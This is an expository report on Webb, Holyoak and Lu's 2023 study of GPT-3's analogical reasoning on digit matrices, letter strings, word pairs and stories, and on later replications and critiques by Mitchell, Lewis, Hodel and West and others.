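# "Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models" (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023): the tests, the results and the dispute

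## The study and its first test, the digit matrices

Analogical reasoning means solving or understanding something new by matching its relations to those of something familiar. Psychologists call the familiar case the source and the new case the target. When a student pictures electrons around a nucleus as planets around the sun, the solar system is the source and the atom is the target. The two match in how the small bodies relate to the large one, even though an electron looks nothing like a planet. Psychologists consider tests of this skill among the best measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

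In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, published in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported that the language model GPT-3 solved several kinds of analogy problem about as well as college students, or better. Taylor Webb and Keith Holyoak worked in the psychology department of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Hongjing Lu worked in both psychology and statistics there. Holyoak had been publishing experiments on human analogy since at least 1980. Webb later moved to Microsoft Research, which he listed as his affiliation in a reply to critics (Webb et al., 2025).

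Webb, Holyoak and Lu called the results "extremely surprising" and the ability "emergent", meaning that nobody had directly trained the model to have it. Many researchers held that a neural network could excel at one narrow task and still be unable to apply an abstract pattern to a new kind of problem, something people do routinely. Earlier researchers studying analogy in neural networks had mostly trained them on large sets of analogy problems, sometimes millions, and then tested them on similar problems. Webb and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could solve such problems zero-shot, meaning with no training on the task and no worked examples in the prompt.

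GPT-3 is a family of models from OpenAI. The base model has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), using more than 400 billion tokens of web text. Webb and colleagues ran their main tests on a later variant, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further on computer code, example prompts with good responses, and human ratings of its answers. They called this variant GPT-3, and this report does the same from here on. They set its temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0, so that the model always chose the most likely next token.

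Outsiders can no longer rerun the experiment on the same model. OpenAI cut off access after 4 January 2024, according to a company email copied into a developer-forum post titled *PSA*. OpenAI offered a similarly trained model as a replacement in its post *GPT-4 API general availability*.

The study used four main kinds of test: grids of digits with a missing cell, puzzles about strings of letters, word pairs of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", and comparisons between short stories. Its argument depended heavily on the digit grids, because the researchers had invented them for the study.

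### How a digit matrix works

Webb and colleagues based the task on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test from 1938 that psychologists still use widely to measure fluid intelligence. A Raven's problem is a 3 × 3 grid of geometric figures with the bottom-right figure missing. The solver has to work out the rules that govern the rows or columns and pick the missing figure from a set of options. GPT-3 could not process images, so Webb and colleagues built a text version, the Digit Matrices, which replaces the figures with digits inside brackets. They took their rule structure from Laura Matzen and colleagues, who had earlier analysed Raven's problems and written software to generate new ones.

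Three of the rules concern how digits change or stay the same across the grid. The others, which Webb and colleagues called logic rules, treat each cell as a set of digits and combine the sets.

| Rule | What holds | Example (commas separate cells, slashes separate rows) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | One digit repeats along a row or column | 5, 1, 9 / 5, 1, 9 / 5, 1, ? | 9 |
| Distribution-of-3 | The same three digits appear in every row or column, in a different order | 6, 2, 4 / 2, 4, 6 / 4, 6, ? | 2 |
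| Progression | Digits rise or fall by 1 or 2 | 3, 5, 7 / 1, 3, 5 / 5, 7, ? | 9 |
| Logic: OR | One cell holds every digit found in either of the other two | 1, 1 6, 6 / 3 1, 3 1 6 2, 6 2 / 3, 3 2, ? | 2 |
| Logic: XOR | One cell holds the digits found in exactly one of the other two | 2 5, 2 8, 5 8 / 2 8, 7 2, 8 7 / 5 8, 8 7, ? | 5 7 |
| Logic: AND | One cell holds only the digits found in both of the others | 2 9 7, 1 9 7, 9 7 / 2 9 5, 1 9 5, 9 5 / 2 9, 1 9, ? | 9 |

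Harder problems combine several of the first three rules by giving each one its own position inside the cell. The paper's worked example has three:

| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| Second row | 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| Third row | 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The left-hand digits are 5, 8, 1 in the first row and 8, 1, 5 in the second, so each row contains the same three digits in a different order. The third row has 1 and 5, so its missing digit is 8. The middle digits follow the constant rule, with 9 throughout the first row, 4 throughout the second and 2 throughout the third. The right-hand digits, like the left-hand ones, follow the distribution-of-3 rule. They are 3, 2 and 7 in some order, and the digit missing from the third row is 3. The answer is 8 2 3.

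In the multiple-choice version, the solver sees eight options. For this problem, four of the wrong ones copy other cells in the grid, and another, 5 2 3, breaks only the rule for the left-hand digit. A solver who has worked out the left-hand digit and either of the others can rule out everything except 8 2 3.

### The comparison with students

Forty-three UCLA undergraduates took the main test online for course credit. The researchers excluded three who got nearly everything wrong and seemed to answer at random, which could only raise the human average. Each of the remaining 40 worked on 32 problems, one from each subtype: six subtypes with one rule, six with two, ten with three, and ten logic subtypes. They first read instructions and saw one easy example. For each problem, they typed their own answer and then chose from the eight options.

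The researchers gave GPT-3 no instructions and no example, only the grid as plain text, with brackets and line breaks, ending in the open bracket of the last cell. They counted whatever it produced before the next closing bracket as its answer. For multiple choice, they attached each option to the grid in turn and used the model to compute how probable the option's tokens were on average. The most probable option counted as its choice. They used up to 40 problems of each subtype, about 1,200 in all.

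GPT-3 scored above the students' average on every major problem type. Webb and colleagues reported the difference as an odds ratio, which here is GPT-3's odds of a right answer divided by the students' odds. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For typed answers the ratio was 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91), so if the students scored 60%, GPT-3 would score about 74%. For multiple choice the ratio was 6.27 (3.28 to 11.99), so if the students scored 60%, GPT-3 would score about 90%.

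The larger figure probably deserves less weight, because the students were comparing eight options with answers they had just typed, while the researchers computed the model's "choice" by ranking probabilities. In the typed version, both the students and the model had to produce the digits, and guessing helps very little. The students' scores also varied widely around their average. Some students outscored GPT-3, and the best solved every problem.

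Webb and colleagues put as much stress on the pattern of errors as on the totals. If GPT-3 found the same problems hard that people find hard, it might be doing something similar to what people do. Across the 32 subtypes, its accuracy and the students' had a correlation of 0.39. That is a real relationship but a loose one, since it accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Within problem types, three things made problems harder for both:

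- Two-rule problems with a progression in them were harder than those without. The odds ratio was 0.41 for students and 0.07 for GPT-3.
- Three-rule problems got harder as the number of different rules rose, with the total held at three (0.61 for each additional rule among students, 0.25 for GPT-3).
- Logic problems were harder when matching digits sat in scrambled positions instead of lining up from cell to cell (0.52 and 0.06).

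These are known effects in human analogy research, and GPT-3 showed all of them in the same direction, but the sizes differed. Scrambling the digits roughly halved the students' odds of a right answer and cut GPT-3's by a factor of about 17. Odds ratios grow when one of the two scores is close to perfect, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference. Still, the results are consistent with GPT-3 sharing some human difficulties and being affected much more by them.

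A second experiment tested the effect of presenting problems in order of difficulty. Another 47 students worked through problems that went from one rule up to five, and GPT-3 did the same in 20 runs, with each earlier problem and its chosen answer left in the prompt. In this order, both the students and GPT-3 did almost as well with five rules as with one. But both did worse on progression problems than when the order was random. These problems came straight after distribution-of-3 problems, which can differ from them by a single digit, and Webb and colleagues thought that both the students and GPT-3 were applying the previous rule to a problem it did not fit.

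The supplement to the preprint, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), which has the same title as the article, compares four GPT-3 variants. One that OpenAI had trained further on public computer code, without the later training on prompts, also did well on the matrices, though it was close to chance on word pairs. The researchers suspected that training on code had helped with the matrices, since both consist of simple characters in highly regular arrangements. They were confident that GPT-3 had never seen these problems, because they had written them themselves, and as far as they knew the format was also new. If so, GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers, but it would still have seen the operations the problems use, since repeating, rotating and counting up are common in text and code.

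### Whether the digits stand in for Raven's test

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has worked on machine analogy for decades, discussed the preprint in January 2023 in a post titled "On Analogy-Making in Large Language Models". She called the matrix result impressive as a case of zero-shot pattern recognition, but disputed that the digit problems matched Raven's in structure and complexity. To turn a Raven's figure into digits, someone has to divide it into objects, separate attributes such as shape and shading, and keep only those that matter to the rule. She considered these steps a large part of the work, and in the digit version the researchers' program had done them before the model received the problems.

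Webb and colleagues, however, compared their students' results with those of 80 people who had taken Raven's original picture test in Matzen's study. Error rates were very similar overall, and similar for one-rule, two-rule and logic problems taken separately (Raven's test has no three-rule problems). They inferred that the two tests probably draw on the same core process, the discovery of abstract rules. They also accepted the point about vision, writing that the digits are "already parsed and disentangled", and left combining such reasoning with visual processing for future work.

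Mitchell replied that people pick objects and attributes out of a picture so easily that removing this step hardly changes their scores. For machines it has often been the hardest step, so two tests can be equally difficult for a student but very unequal for a computer. This seems right. The matrices are still evidence that GPT-3 could find rules in symbols that someone else had prepared, but not that it would have done well on Raven's test itself. Reports that it "beat students at an IQ test" overstate the result.

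### Moving the blank

A different worry is whether the skill survives small changes to the problems. Mitchell and Martha Lewis of the University of Amsterdam tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They repeated three of the four tests on people and on OpenAI models, then altered the problems without changing the underlying reasoning. They reasoned that a solver who reasons abstractly should do about as well on the altered versions, while one who relies on shortcuts or on resemblance to its training data should do much worse. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the study in February 2025 under a narrower title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*.

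Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways. In one version the blank could fall anywhere in the grid, whereas Webb and colleagues had always put it at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits, which ruled out progression problems because the symbols have no order. Lewis and Mitchell recruited 301 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them ten problems. GPT-3 was no longer available, so they tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The participants and the models all had to produce an answer rather than choose from options.

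| Solver | Original problems | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The first column supports the 2023 paper. A different research team, testing different models and different people, also found that the models did better than people. GPT-4's odds of answering correctly were about 1.7 times people's, not far from the original 1.88, though this rough figure doesn't adjust for the mix of problem types. With the blank moved, the ratio falls to about 0.27. People did slightly better than before, while both models' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points, with drops on every problem type. Two later versions of GPT-4 were no more accurate than the one in the table.

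Why the models' scores fell so far is unknown. Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models could locate the blank by asking for its position in a simple grid nine times, moving it to a different cell each time. GPT-4 was right all nine times and GPT-3.5 six times. Yet the two models scored almost the same on the altered problems, which suggests that failing to locate the blank was not the main reason for the drop. In a University of Amsterdam press release, *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), Lewis took the whole study's findings as a sign that the models' reasoning is "less about true abstract understanding and more about pattern matching".

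Another possible explanation is the layout. A model can fill in a missing last cell by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, but to fill a gap in the middle it has to read past the gap and then go back to supply a cell that is not next in the sequence. The models might therefore find the rules equally well in both versions but fail to apply them when the gap is in the middle. Having them write out the whole grid with the gap filled might help distinguish the two explanations, but Lewis and Mitchell report no such test. They also told the models to give only the answer, as briefly as possible, so the models could not write out intermediate steps.

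The other two results also complicate the pattern-matching reading. Swapping digits for symbols barely mattered, so the models were not relying on familiar runs of numbers, at least outside progression problems. And 48% is far above chance, since guessing almost never succeeds on this task. Moving the blank does show that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on the standard layout poorly predicted how they would do on a version that people found no harder. Researchers very likely can no longer find out whether GPT-3 had the same weakness.

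Human scores on the matrices vary between groups. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better on the original problems than the UCLA students had. The students worked for course credit, while Lewis and Mitchell's participants worked for money and were warned that they would lose their payment if they failed hidden attention checks. Some of the gap may also come from a difference in who was counted. The sample sizes that Lewis and Mitchell list for the 2023 students work out at 43 people, not 40, so they seem to have included the three whom Webb and colleagues had excluded for near-random answers. A claim that a model "outperforms humans" on these matrices is therefore about the particular people tested, and a modest lead like this one could shrink or vanish with a more motivated group.

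### A replication on an open model

de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a discussion paper for the Institute for Replication, asked whether the findings were peculiar to OpenAI's model. They ran the tests on Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights anyone can download. No company can withdraw such a model from researchers who have a copy, so others can repeat this version of the experiment for as long as they like.

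They used the original materials for the digit matrices and the letter strings but enlarged the set of stories, which had been too small for the statistical power they wanted. On the matrices and the stories, the effects that Webb and colleagues had reported were again statistically significant and in the same direction. The exception was the letter strings, on which Mixtral, unlike GPT-3, did not surpass the human baseline. Because the study reused the original matrix problems, it did not test what happens when the blank moves, but its results make it hard to attribute the 2023 matrix result to a quirk of one commercial system.

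## Letter-string analogies and the dispute over shuffled alphabets

The study's second test, letter-string puzzles, is much older than the digit matrices, and Mitchell, one of the study's main critics, helped to develop it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the puzzles in the early 1980s, as Mitchell recounts in *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?*, and the two later built computer models of analogy-making around them. A typical puzzle is "If abc changes to abd, what does pqr change to?" Most people answer pqs. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, so they test little besides the ability to see a relation and apply it to a new case.

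These puzzles have no single correct answer. Someone who replies pqd has also followed a rule ("replace the last letter with d"), just a less abstract one. And if abc changes to abd, it is not obvious what xyz should change to, since no letter comes after z.

Webb and colleagues wrote a new set of puzzles in this style and decided for themselves which answer to count as correct. Each puzzle uses one of six transformations:

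| Transformation | Source | Becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d | a b c d e |
| Successor (last letter moves forward) | a b c d | a b c e |
| Predecessor (first letter moves back) | b c d e | a c d e |
| Remove a redundant letter | a b b c d e | a b c d e |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e | a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e | a b c d e |

In the easiest puzzles the target looks just like the source, with different letters: a b c d becomes a b c e, so i j k l becomes i j k m. Webb and colleagues made other puzzles harder with what they called generalizations, which are ways in which the target differs in form from the source. With the same source, the six generalizations give these targets:

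| Generalization | Target |
|---|---|
| Letters to numbers | 1 2 3 4 |
| Grouping | i i j j k k l l |
| Longer target | i j k l m n o p |
| Reversed order | l k j i |
| Interleaved distractors | i x j x k x l x |
| Larger interval | i k m o |

A puzzle can combine up to three of them. In an example from Lewis and Mitchell, a b c becomes a b d, and the solver must work out what l l x k k x j j x i i x becomes. The solver has to ignore the x's, treat each pair as one letter and notice that the letters run backwards. Even then, two answers are reasonable. The solver could move the letter latest in the alphabet forward, turning l l into m m, or continue the backward run with the last pair, turning i i into h h.

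### The 2023 result

Fifty-seven UCLA undergraduates each attempted 24 of these puzzles, six at each level from no generalizations to three. GPT-3 attempted 300 at each level. Its odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students' (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.31). For example, if the students scored 60%, GPT-3 would score about 73%.

Most of that lead came from the puzzles with no generalizations. Each added generalization multiplied the students' odds of a correct answer by 0.66 and GPT-3's by 0.51, so GPT-3's performance fell faster as the puzzles got harder. GPT-3 and the students tended to make more errors on the same kinds of puzzle. Their accuracy across 41 combinations of transformation and generalization had a correlation of 0.7, compared with 0.39 on the digit matrices.

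GPT-3's scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. The main results came from prompts that gave the strings in brackets after the line "Let's try to complete the pattern:". GPT-3 did worse without that line, and also when the puzzle was written as an ordinary sentence ("If a b c d changes to a b c e, then..."). Webb and colleagues noted that even these scores were within one standard deviation of the students' average, but the students' scores varied so much that this is a loose standard.

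In another set of puzzles, GPT-3 had to apply a change in a letter string to a sequence of words. For example, if a b c becomes a b d, "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". Other puzzles used playing cards (jack, queen, king, ace), coins and units of time. GPT-3 did well on these, though its performance varied more across transformations, and Webb and colleagues inferred that it had an abstract notion of "next" that was not tied to the alphabet. Puzzles like these were probably rare or absent online before the study, so memory of earlier puzzles is a poor explanation. However, the word sequences and the alphabet are familiar.

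Pure letter puzzles had been on the web for years. Webb and colleagues asked GPT-3 to describe them or give examples and found no sign of knowledge of them. Critics later asked ChatGPT something similar and got examples, though they conceded that ChatGPT had more training data than GPT-3.

### Changing the alphabet

Counterfactual tasks, which keep a task's logic but change its familiar surface details, are one way to reduce how much a model can rely on memory. For letter strings, the obvious change is to reorder the alphabet and show the solver the new order.

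Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, a commentary that they first posted in 2023 and later expanded with human data, used this alphabet (the spaces only make it easier to read):

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e

They also made the steps two letters long. In their successor puzzles, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b comes two places after k in the shuffled alphabet, so t n j r becomes t n j a. They tested 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington on the original puzzles and on two-letter steps in both the ordinary and shuffled alphabets. The students were about equally accurate on all three.

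On the shuffled puzzles with two-letter steps, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six transformations: extending, successor, predecessor and fixing. On the other two, removing a redundant letter and sorting, every letter of the answer is already in the string, and GPT-3 did about as well as in the original study. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3 did well only on simple puzzles in the standard alphabet, and that its training data probably contained such puzzles.

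They also tested GPT-3 on the shuffled alphabet with one-letter steps, to check that it could handle the new order at all. It kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every transformation except predecessor, and they counted this as a pass. That is a low bar, since a model could pass after losing two thirds of its accuracy. Their students did not find the altered puzzles much harder, contrary to what Webb had expected when they showed him the GPT-3 results before collecting the human data.

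Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven different alphabets for each number, and also made up "alphabets" of symbols. They tested 263 people, and OpenAI had not yet withdrawn GPT-3 when they ran most of this part of their study. These are the average scores over all the alphabets used:

| Solver | No generalizations | One | Two | Three |
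|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 36% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 18% | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 27% | 22% | 20% |

The clearest result is in the first column, where people did about equally well with symbols and with any number of moved letters, while the models got worse as more letters moved, and especially with symbols. The later columns are less informative because everyone did badly on the harder puzzles. The near-tie between people and GPT-3 at one generalization is misleading because only the human average includes symbol puzzles. People found these hard at that level, and GPT-3 was no longer available to be tested on them.

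Lewis and Mitchell's participants also beat all three models on ordinary-alphabet problems with no generalizations, where GPT-3 had gained most of its lead in 2023. GPT-3 scored about the same as in the original study, but the people scored higher than those in the original study. In the replication described earlier, Mixtral had no lead over people on letter strings either. The claim that GPT-3 outperformed people on these puzzles therefore looks weak even for the ordinary alphabet.

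### Was the obstacle counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to both groups in a preprint, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, and published a revised version under the same title in *PNAS Nexus* (2025). They argued that a shuffled alphabet adds a second task to the analogy, because the solver has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list. That takes precise counting, which language models are known to be bad at. On this view, the models scored low because they counted poorly, and their scores were little evidence of how well they grasped analogy.

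To test this, they gave Hodel and West's shuffled puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and compared its results with those of GPT-4 under other conditions and those of about 200 people recruited online.

- GPT-4 alone, told to give only its answer, scored 21.7%.
- GPT-4 using chain-of-thought, meaning that it wrote out its reasoning first, did somewhat better but still clearly worse than people.
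- GPT-4 with code did about as well as people.
- The same code-equipped system, told not to run any code, scored 22.5%.

The last of these shows that running code made the difference, not some hidden instruction in the code-equipped version. Webb and colleagues had not told GPT-4 to use code or hinted that positions mattered. They also tried a second shuffled alphabet, in case GPT-4 had seen Hodel and West's puzzles in training, and got nearly identical results.

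The preprint's results on "extend the sequence" puzzles support the counting explanation. When the steps were two letters long, GPT-4 with code got nine of ten wrong. In those nine it assumed a step of one and did not use code to measure it, while in the one it got right it did use code. Two other puzzle types complicate the explanation, because even with code available GPT-4 got none of 20 "fix the sequence" puzzles right and only 6 of 20 sorting puzzles.

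Many of these wrong answers followed a valid alternative rule. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the shuffled order, but "swap the second and fourth letters" fits just as well. Webb and colleagues classed 16 of the 20 failures on "fix the sequence" as errors of this kind. In a sample of human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined, 39% also followed an alternative rule.

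### One puzzle, two solutions

Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that solving the shuffled puzzles requires using the letters' positions in the alphabet. In one of their examples, which uses Hodel and West's alphabet, b f z t becomes b f z n, and the solver must work out what p d i c becomes.

The solution by position starts by numbering the alphabet from x = 1 to e = 26. Then b f z t is 6 7 8 9, and b f z n is 6 7 8 10, so the last number goes up by one. The target p d i c is 21 22 23 24, and raising its last number by one gives 21 22 23 25, which is p d i s.

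The other solution uses the order of the printed alphabet instead of numbers. In that alphabet, n comes straight after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is again p d i s. Lewis and Mitchell also pointed out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter-string problems to keep arithmetic out, so solving them by subtracting positions defeats that purpose.

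They are clearly right that solving this puzzle doesn't require counting. They also had evidence that GPT-4 could do what the second solution requires. When they showed it an altered alphabet and asked which letter came after a given one, it was always right. It also identified the letter before a given one 97% of the time, even where the shuffle had moved one of the two letters.

But that check covers only half of the solution, because the solver has to notice that n comes right after t in the shuffled alphabet before applying "next letter" to c. Webb and colleagues tested something closer to this step when they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in that alphabet. For distances between two letters back and two letters forward, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, while random guessing among those five values would score 20%.

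The two findings are compatible. GPT-4 could supply the next letter on request but could not reliably work out the relation between two letters it was shown, and a solver must find the rule in the source before applying it to the target. This supports Webb and colleagues' view that a specific weakness limited the model. "Counting" may not be the right name for that weakness, because seeing that n directly follows t takes no counting, and finding the relation in the source is a central part of solving an analogy. Separate scores for neighbouring letters and for letters two apart would help clarify this, but the published figure combines them.

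Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested the analogies and the letter-finding separately. They gave simple letter strings to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models, using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an ordered list of symbols. Adults scored about 90% and children about 65% on all three sets. The models scored somewhat lower in Greek than in Latin, and much lower with symbols. GPT-4o scored 85% in Latin, 63% in Greek and 48% with symbols, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 79%, 74% and 27%.

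They then asked the models directly for the letter one or two places before or after a given one. All the models did worse at two places than at one, which may explain their trouble with two-step analogies. Llama failed on symbols in both tasks, which fits an explanation like Webb and colleagues'. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 found letters about equally well in all three alphabets, and its analogy scores still fell from 68% to 46%, so trouble finding letters in a list is not enough to explain that model's drop. The models could give only very short answers, so the study does not show how well they could have done by reasoning in writing.

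Webb and colleagues also argued that GPT-4, by turning letters into numbers, had recast an unfamiliar problem as a familiar one, as people do when they solve problems by analogy. This argument does not depend on whether counting is necessary. It is a fair point about the combined system of model and code, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-3, which had no such tool, was reasoning abstractly in 2023.

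### The same puzzles in 2026

Newer models have produced different results. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five of them on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet puzzles, with 600 puzzles at each step size.

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
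| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5% on two-letter steps. Four of the five models beat that score, and GLM-5.3 fell well short of it. The human score is low compared with that of Hodel and West's students, who did well on the same kind of puzzle. This may be partly because Hodel and West showed their students an extra example to introduce the shuffled alphabet, while the only example in Webb and colleagues' study did not involve it.

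Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code, which is important to the counting dispute. If they could not, GPT-5.4 overcame the difficulty with counting by reasoning alone, which GPT-4 had managed only in part. If they could, the result extends the 2025 finding to a stronger model. Either way, the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on these puzzles did not reflect a lasting limit of language models.

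The models again did poorly on "fix the sequence". With two-letter steps, Kimi-K3 scored 48%, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Since Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, some of the answers marked wrong may follow valid alternative rules, as most of GPT-4's wrong answers did on the same transformation.

A more serious limit is that all 1,200 puzzles use the same shuffled alphabet, which Hodel and West published in 2023. Data used to train models since then may include it, along with puzzles and answers based on it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish how the models would do on other orderings. Running the same puzzles on a few newly shuffled alphabets would test this with little extra work.

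## Word pairs, stories and problem solving

Digit matrices and letter strings involve only a few artificial relations, such as "next" and "the same". Webb and colleagues used four-term verbal analogies to test whether GPT-3 could also handle relations between things in the world. For example, the solver completes "love : hate :: rich : ?" (love is to hate as rich is to what?) with either "poor" or "wealthy". The answer is "poor", because love and hate are opposites.

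They used four existing sets of such problems. As far as they knew, no other set came with human results to compare against.

| Problem set | Size | Example or format | People compared | GPT-3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Verbal Analogy Test | 80 | vegetable : cabbage :: insect : ? (beetle or frog) | 57 adults | As high or higher |
| Sternberg and Nigro | 200 | month : year :: inch : ? (foot or length) | 20 Yale undergraduates | As high or higher |
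| SAT questions | 374 | Match a given word pair to one of five others | Estimated average of high-school students | Higher than the estimate |
| Jones and colleagues | 120 | drought is to what, as motion is to sickness? (famine or rain) | 241 Wayne State undergraduates | Slightly lower |

The SAT, an American college admission exam, used to include analogies. Webb and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate by Peter Turney and Michael Littman of how well the average SAT taker did on these questions, instead of testing people themselves. That makes this the weakest of the four comparisons.

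GPT-3 was given possible answers to each problem. As with the multiple-choice matrices, Webb and colleagues counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. They left each problem and the chosen answer in the prompt for the next one, because people also carry over what they have just seen. On the three sets with two options, guessing would get half the problems right.

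In the Jones set, half of the problems link words that are close in meaning and half link words that are far apart. Both people and GPT-3 did worse on the distant ones. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were about three times higher on the close ones (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 8.5).

### Why critics left the word pairs alone

Lewis and Mitchell did not retest this task. They thought word-pair analogies come easily to language models, probably because of how the models represent words. A model stores each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings get similar lists. To solve "man : king :: woman : ?", a program can take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man", add those for "woman" and look for the nearest word, which should be "queen". Researchers were solving analogies this way in 2013, before GPT-3 existed.

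*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) reviews the trick's weaknesses. It works less well when the words are far apart in meaning, and it often returns one of the words in the question unless the program excludes them. So embeddings alone probably don't account for GPT-3's scores, but they make the task a poor test of flexible reasoning.

Another, simpler shortcut is to pick a word associated with the third term and ignore the first pair. Petersen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which several language models matched 11-year-olds on word analogies but seemed to solve some of them this way. Some of the UCLA problems allow it. In "vegetable : cabbage :: insect : ?", a solver could choose "beetle" over "frog" without reading the first pair, because a beetle is an insect and a frog is not. The shortcut doesn't work on others, such as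 the problem that offers "poor" and "wealthy" as answers for "rich", because both words are closely associated with it. Running the problems without the first pair would show how many can be solved by association alone, but Webb and colleagues report no such test. They did check for memorised answers by giving GPT-3 only the first pair and asking it to complete the problem, and found no sign that it had memorised the rest.

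### Stories with the same causes

The story test was harder for GPT-3, and was the only one of the four on which students clearly outperformed it. The test concerns higher-order relations, or relations between relations, such as one event causing another. Some theories treat these as the core of analogical reasoning, because two situations can share many details and still work in different ways.

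The stories come from a 1993 study by the psychologist Dedre Gentner and colleagues. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla with featherless arrows and misses. Karla realises that he wants feathers and gives him some, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The solver reads this source story, then judges which of two target stories is the better analogy.

In a near analogy, the targets have similar characters and a similar setting, here an eagle and a sportsman with a crossbow. In the correct target, the sportsman shoots at the eagle and misses, she gives him tailfeathers, and he promises to leave eagles alone. In the incorrect one, she gives him the feathers first in return for the promise, and he later kills her with a bolt fitted with them. The events are much the same, but the gift leads to peace only in the correct target.

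In a far analogy, the targets share only relations with the source. In one example, both targets are about Zerdia, a country that makes excellent computers. In the correct target, a neighbour attacks Zerdia with badly aimed missiles, and Zerdia then offers to sell it computers and gets a promise of peace. In the incorrect target, Zerdia sells the neighbour a computer first, and the neighbour then uses Zerdian computers to guide the missiles that defeat Zerdia.

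Fifty-four UCLA undergraduates each judged 18 source stories, half with near targets and half with far ones. They could also answer that both targets were equally analogous. GPT-3 completed 72 comparisons, covering all 18 stories with both kinds of target and with the two targets in both orders. Its odds of a right answer were 0.37 times the students' (0.21 to 0.63), so if the students scored 87%, GPT-3 would score about 71%. Fifteen of the students got every story right.

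GPT-3 was reliably better than chance on near analogies but not on far ones. Webb and colleagues set chance at 50%, and the p-value for far analogies was 0.065, meaning that pure guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% about 6.5% of the time. The reported p-values correspond to 27 right answers out of 36 on near analogies and 24 out of 36 on far ones, a difference of only three. GPT-3 may well have had some ability to solve far analogies, but the test was too small to establish it.

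GPT-4 came out before the article did, and Webb and colleagues added a test of it. They had no programmatic access to the model, so they typed the stories into the ChatGPT website and tested it only on this task. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on near analogies and got 27 of 36 far ones right. Webb and colleagues thought larger models would probably become still more sensitive to causal relations.

### Answer order and wording

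Lewis and Mitchell noticed in the GPT-4 data that the model did much better when the correct story came first. They repeated the far analogies with GPT-4 and with 245 people, who each judged six stories and earned a dollar for every right answer.

| Solver | Correct story first | Correct story second | Overall | Correct story paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Webb and colleagues) | 16 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 75% | not tested |
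| GPT-4 (Lewis and Mitchell) | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 86% | 72% |
| People (Lewis and Mitchell) | 78% | 78% | 78% | 70% |

The order effect looks real. It appeared in both sets of results, and combined, GPT-4 got 34 of 36 right when the correct story came first and 24 of 36 when it came second. GPT-4's choices were therefore influenced by something irrelevant to the analogy, which made no difference to people. But its overall score was still higher than theirs, so the bias doesn't show that it was worse at finding the analogy.

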